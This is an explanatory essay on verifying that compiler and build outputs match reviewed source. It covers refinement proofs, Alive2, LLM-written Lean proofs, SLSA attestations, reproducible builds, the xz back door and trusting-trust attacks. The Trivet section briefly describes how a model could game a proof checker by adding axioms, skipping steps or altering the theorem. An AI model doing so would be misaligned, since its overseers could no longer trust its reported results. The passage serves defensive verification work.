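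A programmer can also write an unwanted function into the source. All of its machine code then has correct links to source lines. Only someone who reads those lines, or traces them back to the requirements, can discover that nobody asked for the function.

For functions added during compilation, a stronger check would compare the source and the output directly instead of relying on the compiler's links. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) proposes one such method and describes Charon, a compiler that implements it for a subset of C. A checker calculates one integer from the source and another from the machine code, using a fixed set of rules for each. Matching integers certify that the machine code contains "all and only the statements from the source code", in the same order and with the same dependencies between the values they set and use. The extra copy of the total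 should therefore change the integer calculated from the machine code, even though its link to line 3 looks normal.

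## Proving that output and source agree

An optimising compiler changes a program's statements, so a check on its output has to compare what the source and output programs do, rather than just match their statements as Charon does. A proof that the two programs agree can cover every possible input without identifying which source line produced which instruction.

"Agree" needs a careful definition, even for the toy program. Suppose a compiler uses a single instruction for `tax = 0.20 * price` and `total = price + tax`, on a machine that keeps three significant digits and rounds halves up. For a price of 8.79, separate instructions round the tax from 1.758 to 1.76 and the total from 10.55 to 10.6. The combined instruction rounds only once, from 10.548 to 10.5. Real processors keep many more digits, but the last digit can differ in the same way. The compiler may combine the steps if the language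 permits either result, but not if it requires rounding after each step.

### Refinement

If the language permits either result, the source allows two behaviours and the output needs only one of them. Let S(i) be the set of behaviours that the source allows on input i, and T(i) the set that the output can show. The output is a **refinement** of the source if

T(i) ⊆ S(i) for every input i.

A compiler may therefore rule out some of the behaviours that the source allows, but it may not add new ones. If the source allows only one behaviour for each input, the output must have that behaviour.

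For some inputs, the language does not define what a program does. Programmers call this **undefined behaviour**, and S(i) then contains every possible behaviour. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr compare a function that divides x by y with one that does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. The second refines the first, because division by zero is undefined and any result, including 8888, is therefore acceptable. The first does not refine the second, because it replaces a definite result with undefined behaviour.

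LLVM has two main degrees of undefined behaviour. Division by zero is immediate, and anything may happen. Other operations, such as an addition that overflows when the compiler has marked it as never overflowing, produce a value called **poison**. Poison spreads through later calculations and does no harm unless the program uses it where it needs a definite value, for example to choose a branch. A compiler can therefore calculate something early, before it knows whether the program will need the result. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the source function does on each input:

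| Source function | What the output function may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any other value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns a definite value | Return the same value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |

These rules are easy to break. *Alive2 Part 2* describes LLVM optimisations that replaced a test of `x` and a nested test of `y` with a single test of `x & y`. If `x` is false and `y` is poison, the source never tests `y`, but the optimised program branches on poison. LLVM's `freeze` instruction prevents this by turning poison into an arbitrary but fixed value.

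### Proving the compiler correct once

CompCert is a C compiler for critical embedded software, and its developers proved that its output refines its source. Leroy (2011) states the theorem in *Verifying a compiler* in a form that a proof assistant can check. If CompCert compiles a program to assembly code, and no behaviour of the program "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation, then every behaviour of the assembly code is one that the program allows. The theorem does not cover programs that can go wrong.

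A program's behaviour here means whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, plus a record of its input and output operations. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a stray copy of the total to ordinary memory, like the one in the tampered toy program, because that copy is not an input or output operation. The theorem also covers only the steps after the compiler has read the source text and before another tool turns the assembly code into machine code.

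CompCert's proof took 50,000 lines and four person-years. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article from the project behind Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification*, quotes a study that used random C programs to find more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the researchers could no longer find wrong code from CompCert's development version, which was not true of any other compiler they tested.

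### Checking each result

Most programmers use compilers that weren't designed to be proved correct. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) estimated that LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and considered a full proof impractical. **Translation validation**, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998, checks each of the compiler's results instead. A checker takes a program before and after a transformation and tries to prove that the second version refines the first. Nobody has to trust the compiler, but a successful check covers only those two versions.

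Alive2 does this automatically for single functions in LLVM's internal language. It turns both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for an input on which refinement fails. It splits the search into simpler checks, such as whether the output can trigger undefined behaviour or return poison when the source does not, and whether the two can return different values or leave different contents in memory. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the transformation is valid within Alive2's limits. Because Alive2 compares memory, it should reject an extra copy of the total that remains visible after the function ends.

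Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, which LLVM had been passing, and reported 47 new bugs. Developers had fixed 28 of them by the time of the paper. Lopes and Regehr explain that such a test might check only that the compiler replaced a division with a shift, whereas Alive2 checks the result for every input.

A successful result from Alive2 covers only a limited number of loop iterations, because the tool copies the loop body a fixed number of times and ignores any further iterations. If the compiler packs 32 iterations into one, Alive2 needs 64 copies to cover two iterations of the new loop. It cannot check changes that span several functions, such as inlining, and some calculations take the solver too long. Users also have to trust Alive2's own 23,000 lines of code, the solver, and the part of LLVM that reads the programs.

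They also have to trust its account of what each instruction means, and those meanings were not always settled. LLVM's reference manual, written in English, was vague about how an instruction that selects one of two values should treat poison. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Each part could be correct by its own reading while the whole compiler produced wrong code. No solver could determine which reading was right, so the researchers took the options to LLVM's developers and helped them agree on one.

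### Proofs written by a language model

Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, uses a language model to write the proofs. The proof assistant Lean then checks them with its kernel, a small core program.

An ordinary program first writes the theorem to prove, using the two versions of the function. It handles the routine cases, such as those in which the source is undefined, and leaves gaps for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills the gaps and uses Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also has to confirm. Trivet accepts a completed proof of refinement only under four conditions:

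1. The kernel accepts the proof.
2. The proof contains no `sorry` or `admit`, commands that let an author skip a step.
3. The proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms.
4. The theorem and the definitions of both functions are unchanged.

The last three conditions rule out ways to pass the kernel's check without proving what was asked. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in a review of another set of Lean proofs. A model could declare the difficult part an axiom, or it could change the theorem to an easier one. Anyone who receives a machine-written proof on any subject can apply the same conditions.

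Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 LLVM transformations, half of them invalid, and it settled 147. Some cases fixed the size of the numbers, for example at 32 bits, while others required an answer for every permitted size.

| Transformations | Cases | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, fixed size, valid | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| No loops, fixed size, invalid | 30 | 30 | 29 |
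| No loops, any size, valid | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| No loops, any size, invalid | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| With loops, valid | 14 | 14 | not compared |
| With loops, invalid | 14 | 13 | not compared |

The comparison in the first row depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. They picked 15 of the 30 because Alive2 struggled with them, and it validated only five of those within two hours. It validated each of the other 15 in less than a second, while Trivet took about eight minutes on a typical one. One case that Alive2 failed to validate was the claim that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. This is easy to prove with algebra, but Alive2's solver works with individual bits. Trivet proved it for 32-bit numbers in 339 seconds. A developer could sensibly try Alive2 first and use Trivet if Alive2 times out.

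The case that Trivet failed to settle replaces a loop, which starts at zero and adds x to a running total n times, with the product x × n. The replacement is wrong, although it looks right, because when n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model used up its attempts without finding this counterexample, and Trivet failed safely by leaving the case unresolved.

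Trivet so far handles only whole-number operations, not memory or decimal arithmetic, and it accepts a loop only if the optimised version has none. Within these limits, proofs cost little, averaging $1.47 for the 47 valid, loop-free cases that the model could also prove without the prepared structure.

None of the four conditions helps if the theorem was wrong from the start. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critical account of the verification company Cryspen, gives an example from the company's code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard. Proofs were meant to check the code against a formal specification, but the specification had calculated a different function from the standard since its first version in August 2024. Symbolic Software also reports that the build settings made the checker accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, although a status file listed the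 module as fully verified. A ban on skipped proofs would have exposed the unchecked module, but completing the proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

### Equivalence checking in chip design

Chip designers routinely check that a netlist behaves the same as its source circuit description. A logic equivalence checker pairs each register and output in the source with its counterpart in the netlist; these pairs are called **compare points**. For each pair, the tool follows the logic back to the nearest registers or inputs and searches for values there that make the two versions give different results.

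In the toy circuit, the lowest bit of `total` is 1 if exactly one of a and b, the lowest bits of `price` and `tax`, is 1. The synthesis tool might build this as "a or b, but not both", using different gates from those a designer would draw. The two versions agree for all four combinations of a and b, so this compare point passes. Larger pieces of logic have too many combinations to try, so the equivalence checker uses a solver.

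If every compare point passes and both circuits start with the same register values, their registers match after one clock tick, and therefore after every later one, so the checker doesn't have to simulate a long run. But because it also doesn't have to work out which gates perform the addition, it links the source and netlist only at the compare points.

Synthesis tools can move registers to balance the delays between them, which removes compare points. Designers must then either use a slower check that follows the circuits over several clock cycles or turn this optimisation off. A netlist register with no counterpart in the source appears in a list of unmatched points, and someone has to explain it, much as AdaCore's analysts had to explain instructions that the compiler added.

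After routing, designers use a different check, called **layout versus schematic**. A tool identifies the transistors and wires from the shapes in the layout, writes them out as a netlist and compares it with the intended one. Both must contain the same components with the same connections. If a stray piece of metal joins two wires, for example, the recovered netlist has one wire where the intended netlist has two. The check compares structure rather than behaviour because drawing the shapes should not change the circuit. A successful match therefore also pairs the components in the layout with those in the intended netlist, but the check does not detect errors in the intended netlist itself.

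### When a correct compiler removes a check

A reviewer can still be surprised by output that refines its source. Consider this line of C, in which `x` is a signed 32-bit number:

`if (x + 1 < x) report_error();`

The programmer expects this line to report an error when `x + 1` overflows. The largest possible value of `x` is 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648, which is smaller than `x`. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so an optimising compiler may delete the line.

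| Value of `x` | What the source allows | Output without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,147,483,647 | No error report, because `x + 1` is larger than `x` | No error report |
| 2,147,483,647 | Anything, because the addition overflows | No error report |

In both rows, the output does something the source allows, so a correct checker has to accept the deletion. In LLVM's terms, the addition in the second row produces poison and the program branches on it, which is immediate undefined behaviour.

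A compiler that keeps the check is also correct. An unoptimised build may contain the addition and the comparison, and report the error as the programmer expected. A team could test that build, see the error report, and then release an optimised build that does not report the error, even though both builds refine the same source.

The proof does not alert anyone that a line has been removed, but source links might, because a reviewer who traces forward from the line would find no instructions for it. This would be only a clue, since compilers also remove many lines harmlessly. Alive2 can help if someone thinks to ask the right question. *Musings on computer systems* used it to find out whether a compiler could remove a bounds check, by testing whether the function without the check was a valid optimisation of the function with it.

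One remedy is to compile with `-fwrapv`, a GCC and Clang option that changes the meaning of the source so that signed numbers wrap around. The second row then allows only an error report, so deleting the check is no longer a refinement. Alternatively, the programmer can avoid the overflow by comparing `x` with the largest possible value before adding anything.

### Security properties for 123 libraries

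A person can also prove that the output has a particular property without comparing it with the source. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large project of this kind with the verification company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

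The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds generated inputs to small test programs and looks for crashes. This testing can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected result, that the programs don't crash, as a claim about every input up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proofs' conditions, and readers can infer from these what the proofs don't cover.

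| Specified | Not specified |
|---|---|
| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Whether the library's results are right |
| 239 entry points used by the tests | Code that these entry points do not reach |
| Inputs smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux | Programs with several threads, other processors, and any difference between real Linux and the model |

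The proofs exclude a serious class of security faults, but they do not establish that a library does only what its users want. A library that decompressed a file into the wrong text would still meet this specification, provided it exited normally and no assertion failed. A library that copied private data to another part of its memory would also meet it, if the program was allowed to write there.

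Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, because the proof would fail if the compiler introduced an error that could crash the program. The proof does not cover a version of the library for another type of processor, because that is a different output. It also does not show that a user's copy is the one Claude verified. Techniques such as rebuilding the software and comparing the results can check this.

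Claude also found and patched bugs, so some guarantees may hold only for the patched code. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and parts of the system that users have to trust. It has invited others to check the work.

### Judging the specification

Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because anyone can rerun the checker, but people do need to read what the proofs rest on. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project on the code behind the messaging app Signal, with about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's instructions and the properties to prove, such as that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. That is 250 lines of proof for each line a person has to trust, but 26,000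 lines are still a lot to review.

A mistake in those lines can make a valid proof worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three tests: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification expresses the requirement. The paper proposes automating the second test by looking for a name from the specification in the program's stated guarantees. A specification that defines "valid" as true for every number passes this check because the name appears in the guarantees. Only someone who knows the requirement can tell that the definition fails to express it.

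Lecture notes from MIT (2026) likewise leave this risk with the human, since Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is what the author meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the specification, the model of the program and the assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with such work, but their example supports the point. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model formalise one of the company's code libraries, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

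Even a good specification can leave out the code that a program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the space set aside for some data. The fault was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, not in the verified program.

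One way to judge a specification is to look for a bad program that would satisfy it. If the specification for a compression program requires only that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, a program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it but compresses nothing. The specification can't require every file to become smaller, because no program can do that without losing information. Whoever wants the program has to decide which files should shrink and by how much. Instructions to AI agents often leave this kind of decision open.

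## Whether the output came from the source that was reviewed

Someone who downloads a verified program must check whether their copy is the file the proof covers, and a reviewer who approved the source must check whether the released file came from it. An attacker can replace the file after the build, or interfere with the build itself, without changing the reviewed source.

Both checks rely on hashes. A **hash** is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can also identify a **commit**, one saved version of the source in a repository. Changing the tax rate in the toy program from 0.20 to 0.25 would produce a new commit with a different hash.

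### What a build attestation contains

The simplest way to vouch for a file is to sign its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but it doesn't show whether the signer built, tested or merely approved the file. With an **attestation**, the signer makes this explicit by signing a statement about the file.

The in-toto framework provides a general format for such statements. The subject identifies one or more files by hash, the predicate contains the claims about them, and an envelope around both carries the signature. The framework leaves the choice of claims open, but a specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines them for software builds.

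Suppose a company releases the toy program as a file called `taxcalc`. Its attestation might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `taxcalc`, hash `5e1f…` | The downloaded file has this hash |
| Builder | The company's hosted build service | The verifier trusts this service, and the signature is from its key |
| Build type | "Compile from a repository" | This is the usual process for `taxcalc` |
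| External parameters | Repository `shop/taxcalc`, branch `main` | The repository is the official one, and there are no unexpected settings |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit `7fd1…`, compiler version | The commit is the one the reviewers approved |

The last row matters most to a reviewer but is the least dependable. A branch such as `main` moves to a new commit with every change, so its name does not identify the approved version. The commit's hash usually belongs in the list of dependencies, and SLSA requires only a best effort to complete that list, even at its highest build level.

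### Who signs

SLSA has three build levels, which differ mainly in how hard it is to forge an attestation:

1. At level 1, an attestation has to exist, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It can still catch mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is missing from the official repository.
2. At level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and signs the attestation. A verifier can then detect changes that someone makes to the file or the attestation afterwards.
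3. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key away from the build steps and prevents one build from influencing another.

The key needs this protection because a build can run almost any code, including code from other projects. A malicious component that could read the key during a build could sign a false attestation for any file. Even at level 3, the build steps are allowed to supply the output's hash. This adds little risk, because whoever controls the build steps already decides what the output will be.

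A level 3 attestation is still only as trustworthy as the build service and its staff. Attackers compromised the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code during each build. SLSA's stricter requirements would make such an attack harder, but level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the build service.

### What a verifier compares

An attestation has no effect until somebody checks it. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying files, describes two main steps. The verifier first checks the signature and the file's hash, and confirms that the builder is on a list of trusted build services. The verifier then compares the repository, the build type and the parameters with what they expect for that package.

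The second step catches an attacker who uses a trusted service to build from the wrong source. Anyone may be able to copy the `taxcalc` repository, add a back door and have the same service build the altered copy. The attestation would have a valid signature and the right hash, but it would name the wrong repository.

Verifiers can get their expectations in several ways. They can accept the first version of a package and investigate if a later attestation differs, but this protects them only if the first version was sound. The producer can also tell them what to expect, or the package's name can determine the repository, as it does in Go.

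If a build's parameters include a list of commands that changes every time, a verifier cannot tell a normal list from a malicious one. SLSA recommends keeping the commands in the repository, so that the verifier only has to check the repository's name. Reviewers can then see any change to the commands, because it is a change to the source.

### Evidence that someone reviewed the source

A build attestation does not show that anyone reviewed the commit. Version 1.2 of the specification, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a separate set of levels for this. SLSA's *Source* defines level 1 as the use of a version control system. At level 2, the platform hosting the repository preserves its history and issues an attestation for each new revision, recording who made the change and when. At level 3, the platform also enforces rules the organisation has chosen, such as requiring every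 change to pass the tests.

Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, either the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so an author cannot add something after approval. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a review by an AI agent does not count. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, as long as no one can change the robot's code on their own.

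SLSA treats anything that a person wrote or reviewed as source and does not trace it any further back. Code from an AI agent therefore becomes source once a person has reviewed it, and the instruction behind it is outside the record. (Signed records of agent sessions could extend the trail.)

Even at the highest SLSA build and source levels, an attestation does not show that the source is harmless, because two reviewers can miss the same fault. SLSA also does not cover producers who intentionally publish malicious software, and it rates a program separately from its dependencies.

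### Building the same source twice

A second party can check the build service by repeating the build. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) calls a build **reproducible** if the same source, build tools and other dependencies always give exactly the same bits. When two parties build the same commit and get different hashes, at least one of the builds used or added something else.

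When two builds of the same source differ, the cause is usually harmless. If a compiler writes the current time into its output, two builds run a minute apart will not match. Of the 422 causes Debian's developers had documented by November 2023, 30% involved timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% the name of the folder where the build ran. Developers can remove many of these differences, for example by having the tools use an agreed time, such as the commit time.

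The rebuilders also have to be independent of each other. SLSA gives the example of several rebuilders that all run the same software. An attacker who finds one flaw in that software could compromise them all, and their matching results would then not show that the output came from the reviewed source.

Drexel and colleagues set up an independent verifier for Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. It looks for new packages every five minutes, rebuilds them with the same instructions and dependencies, and publishes whether each rebuilt package matches the original bit for bit. It retries failures, waiting longer after each attempt. After an initial period on larger machines, the verifier needed only a small cloud server and a refurbished PC.

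Using the verifier, the researchers found a fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. The packaging script chose the version of one dependency before updating the package's own version number, so the official packages had used a different version of the dependency from the one their instructions required. The build record listed the version correctly, but the mismatch was discovered only when someone tried to repeat the build. In fwupd, which updates the firmware of Linux devices, the cause was an ordinary timestamp, and the researchers supplied a fix.

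Drexel and colleagues cite overall rates from the Reproducible Builds project, whose tests in November 2023 found that 75.8% of Arch Linux packages and 95.2% of packages in a Debian release were reproducible. In *Lila*, Malka and Engelen (2026) cite a rate above 90% for more than 80,000 packages in the Nix collection. Their system, Lila, collects signed reports of output hashes from many independent builders, so that no single organisation has to rebuild everything. It had received more than 150,000 reports, although they all go to one central server.

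### Python packages

Linux distributions mostly build packages on their own machines from instructions they keep, but registries for programming languages often receive finished packages from developers, who may have built them anywhere. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested how well rebuilding works for PyPI, the main registry for Python. They took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,400 popular packages and excluded those with compiled components, which left 10,449 releases. They tried to rebuild each release with two automatic tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild.

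| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produced a package | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Its Python source matched the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| The whole package was identical, bit for bit | 1,092 | 1,131 |

Only 15.4% of Macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published package. Many of the differences were not in the program itself. A Python package contains one file that records which tool built it and another that lists the hashes of the other files, so a newer version of the tool changes both files even if the program is the same.

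Dietrich and White wrote a comparison tool that ignores such differences, along with comments and formatting. Among rebuilds with matching source, 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published package under the tool's rules. Unlike a bit-for-bit match, this result requires a reviewer to accept those rules about what to ignore.

In one case, a genuine attestation led to the wrong source. Macaron used the attestation for version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package to find the source commit. The attestation recorded the commit that had started the release process, which then made another commit to update the version number. Macaron built the earlier commit and produced version 1.5.1. Its developers have since corrected this.

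### Reproducible but not verifiable

The freezegun rebuild failed because the tool started from the wrong commit. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) use this problem to distinguish reproducible builds from verifiable packages. A build is reproducible if someone who has the right source, tools and instructions gets the same result. A package is verifiable if an outsider who starts with only the published package can identify the source, tools and instructions and then reproduce it.

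The researchers tested the latest versions of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. For each package, their program looked for the source commit, rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published version. It counted the two as a match if they differed only in details such as timestamps, documentation or certain metadata. The table shows the results for packages without attestations.

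| Registry | Language | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | Rust | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| npm | JavaScript | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| PyPI | Python | 49.1% | 64.6% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 70.9% | 79.4% |

The program also built every package twice and compared the two results. Depending on the registry, between 93% and 100% of these pairs were identical, so builds were nearly always repeatable once the inputs were fixed. The difficulty was finding the original inputs. The most common reason for an incomplete rebuild was that the program could not identify the source commit.

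Packages with attestations did better. On npm, for example, the program completed 72.4% of rebuilds, and 73.2% of those matched. To find out whether the attestations were responsible, Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using them. Using the attestations added only 0.8 percentage points to the share of packages verified on Crates.io, 1.5 on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Projects that publish attestations seem to be easier to rebuild anyway, because of how they build and release their software.

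An attestation can identify the commit but leave out much of what a rebuilder needs. The researchers examined 134 attested packages that differed from their rebuilds. They attributed 61% of the causes to different versions of the build tools or dependencies, or to files that the release process had changed or generated. In one package, a tool had been updated from version 3.2.3 to 3.2.6 and generated different code.

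The rates are lower bounds for the packages tested, since a rebuilder who investigated each project's build process might succeed more often. But Solarin and colleagues left out packages with no public repository, which made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of each registry, so the rates for whole registries could be lower.

### The xz back door

xz is a compression program that many Linux systems use. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins through a program called ssh took half a second longer than usual on some of his machines. Freund traced the delay to xz's library and found a back door. Anyone with a particular key could use it to run commands on an affected computer.

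*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) recounts that someone using the name Jia Tan had worked towards the backdoor for three years. Jia Tan made legitimate contributions, gained the trust of xz's maintainer and eventually received permission to change the repository.

The source for the two affected releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, was available in two forms. GitHub, which hosted the repository, automatically generated a snapshot of it for each release. Jia Tan prepared and signed a separate release archive, which many Linux distributions used to build xz. *Re* (Walton, 2024), a reply on a security mailing list, quotes Freund's announcement that one portion of the back door was "solely in the distributed tarballs", meaning the release archives. The rest was in the public repository but inactive without that portion. A reviewer could have read every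 line of the repository's build instructions without finding the step that activated the back door.

An archive can differ from its repository for harmless reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards this as a feature, because a maintainer can add ready-made manual pages and configuration scripts that save users work. A distribution that rejected every archive that differed from its repository would reject many harmless ones.

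The signature on the archive gave no protection because Jia Tan was entitled to sign it. A distribution's build attestation could truthfully have listed the malicious archive as its input. SLSA classes a source archive as a package, because somebody made it from a commit, so the archive should have its own attestation. If distributions had accepted only archives that a trusted service had built from the official repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the missing portion in the repository too, where other people might have noticed it.

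Reproducible builds could have caught the back door only if the rebuilder started from something other than the malicious archive. xz builds reproducibly, so rebuilding from that archive would have produced the same malicious program, bit for bit. SLSA lists this as a general limit of rebuilding, which does not address threats in the source.

Malka, who helps develop the Linux distribution NixOS, argues that a different comparison could have revealed the back door. A distribution would build xz once from the release archive and once from GitHub's snapshot, then compare the resulting programs. The archive's extra manual pages and scripts should not affect the finished program, so any difference should be investigated. NixOS developers usually build from GitHub's snapshots, but they could not do so for xz because building it from the snapshot requires a tool that depends on xz. NixOS therefore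 used the archive and distributed the malicious version. Malka proposes adding the snapshot build once the necessary tools exist.

Comparing the two builds might not have been enough. The back door installed itself only on certain Linux distributions, so on other systems the builds might have been identical. Jia Tan could also have put all of the malicious code in the repository. It would have been easier for a reviewer to find there, but both builds would have contained it, so comparing them would have shown no difference.

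The developers of the PostgreSQL database close the gap earlier by making the release archive itself reproducible. Anyone can generate the archive from the repository and check that it matches the released one, even if it contains files that are not in the repository. This works on any system, but each project has to adopt it, and a distribution cannot do that for the project.

### A compromised compiler

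Someone who rebuilds a program from the right commit still relies on a compiler, which could add a back door. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explained how a compiler could do this to a login program even when the source code of both is clean, so a reviewer could read both and find nothing wrong.

Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so developers use the existing compiler to build the next version. An attacker can modify a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and copies the whole modification into any compiler it builds. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source. Anyone who uses the infected compiler to build a new one from that clean source gets another infected compiler. As Drexel and colleagues point out, independent rebuilders who all use the infected compiler will produce identical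 files, each with the back door.

David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect this in 2005, called **diverse double-compiling**. It needs a second compiler that the tester trusts. Write c(s) for the program that compiler c produces from source s. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its source and T the trusted compiler. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the source with the trusted compiler to get X = T(s).
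2. Compile the same source again with the result to get Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will normally contain different instructions, because T has its own way of translating a program. But if T translates s correctly, X behaves as s describes. An honest A behaves in the same way, so the two should produce the same output from the same source. If A was originally built by compiling s with itself, then

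A = A(s) = X(s) = Y.

An infected A contains code that is missing from Y, so the comparison fails. It can also fail when A is not infected, for example if the compiler writes the time into its output.

The test assumes that T does not carry the same attack. T may be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it translates s correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would also have to infect T in a way that affects how it compiles the source of A. If the test succeeds, A corresponds to its source, but the test would not detect a back door written openly in that source.

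Developers can also avoid starting with a ready-made compiler by using a **bootstrappable build**. They start with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, use it to build a simple assembler, and then build more capable tools until they have a modern compiler. Malka reports that developers of Guix, a system similar to Nix, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes. Someone still has to review the source of every tool built from it.

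## Records of what an AI agent was told and did

SLSA traces a released file back to a reviewed commit and stops there. If an AI agent wrote the commit, a reviewer who wants to know what the agent was asked to do needs a record of its session. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to raise the tax rate in the toy program to 25% and round the total to whole cents. The agent reads the file, runs the tests and commits two changed lines:

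2. `tax = 0.25 * price`
3. `total = round(price + tax, 2)`

The software around the agent can save the instruction, the name of the model, the list of changed files and the hash of the commit. It can also save the **trajectory**, the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for trajectories, with five kinds of entry:

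| Entry | Example from the session |
|---|---|
| Message | The developer's instruction, or the agent's closing summary |
| Tool call | A request to replace lines 2 and 3 |
| Tool result | The output of the tests |
| Reasoning | The model's notes on how to round |
| System event | The start of the session, or a change in the agent's permissions |

The diff contains only the two changed lines. If the agent had also uploaded the file to a website, the diff would look the same, but the trajectory would contain the tool call.

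Coding agents differ in what they log. An earlier draft of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) drew on 1,452 sessions from five agents. All five logged the name and arguments of each tool call, and four logged the results. The agent in the code editor Cursor logged no times, session identifiers or model names, so no one could tell from its log alone which model had made a change.

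### The fields of an Agent Trace record

A trajectory can be very long, and a reviewer who is puzzled by one line wants only the part that explains it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a specification that the editor's makers published in January, defines a record that links lines of code to conversations. A record for the tax change might contain the following:

| Level | Field | Example | Required? |
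|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Version, identifier and time | `0.1.0`, a unique number, 23 January at 14:30 | Yes |
| Record | Version control system and revision | Git, commit `7fd1…` | No |
| Record | Tool | The coding agent's name and version | No |
| File | Path | `taxcalc.py` | Yes |
| Conversation | Web address | A link to the session | No |
| Conversation | Contributor | AI, with the model's name | No |
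| Line range | First and last line | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Line range | Hash of the lines | `9f2e…` | No |

A file can list several conversations, and each conversation can list several line ranges. The contributor label, which is human, AI, mixed or unknown, normally applies to a whole conversation, but a single range can override it, for example when one agent hands over to another. Tools can also add their own data, such as a confidence score or the name of a program that reformatted the code.

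Much of the information a reviewer would want is optional. The smallest valid record in the specification shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without identifying the conversation, model or commit. Even a full record links to the conversation instead of including its text, so a reviewer who cannot open the link cannot read the conversation. The link also leads to the whole conversation, which may cover many changes, so the reviewer has to find the relevant message.

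Cursor says the specification does not track legal ownership or the training data behind the model's output, assess the quality of the code, or require any particular interface.

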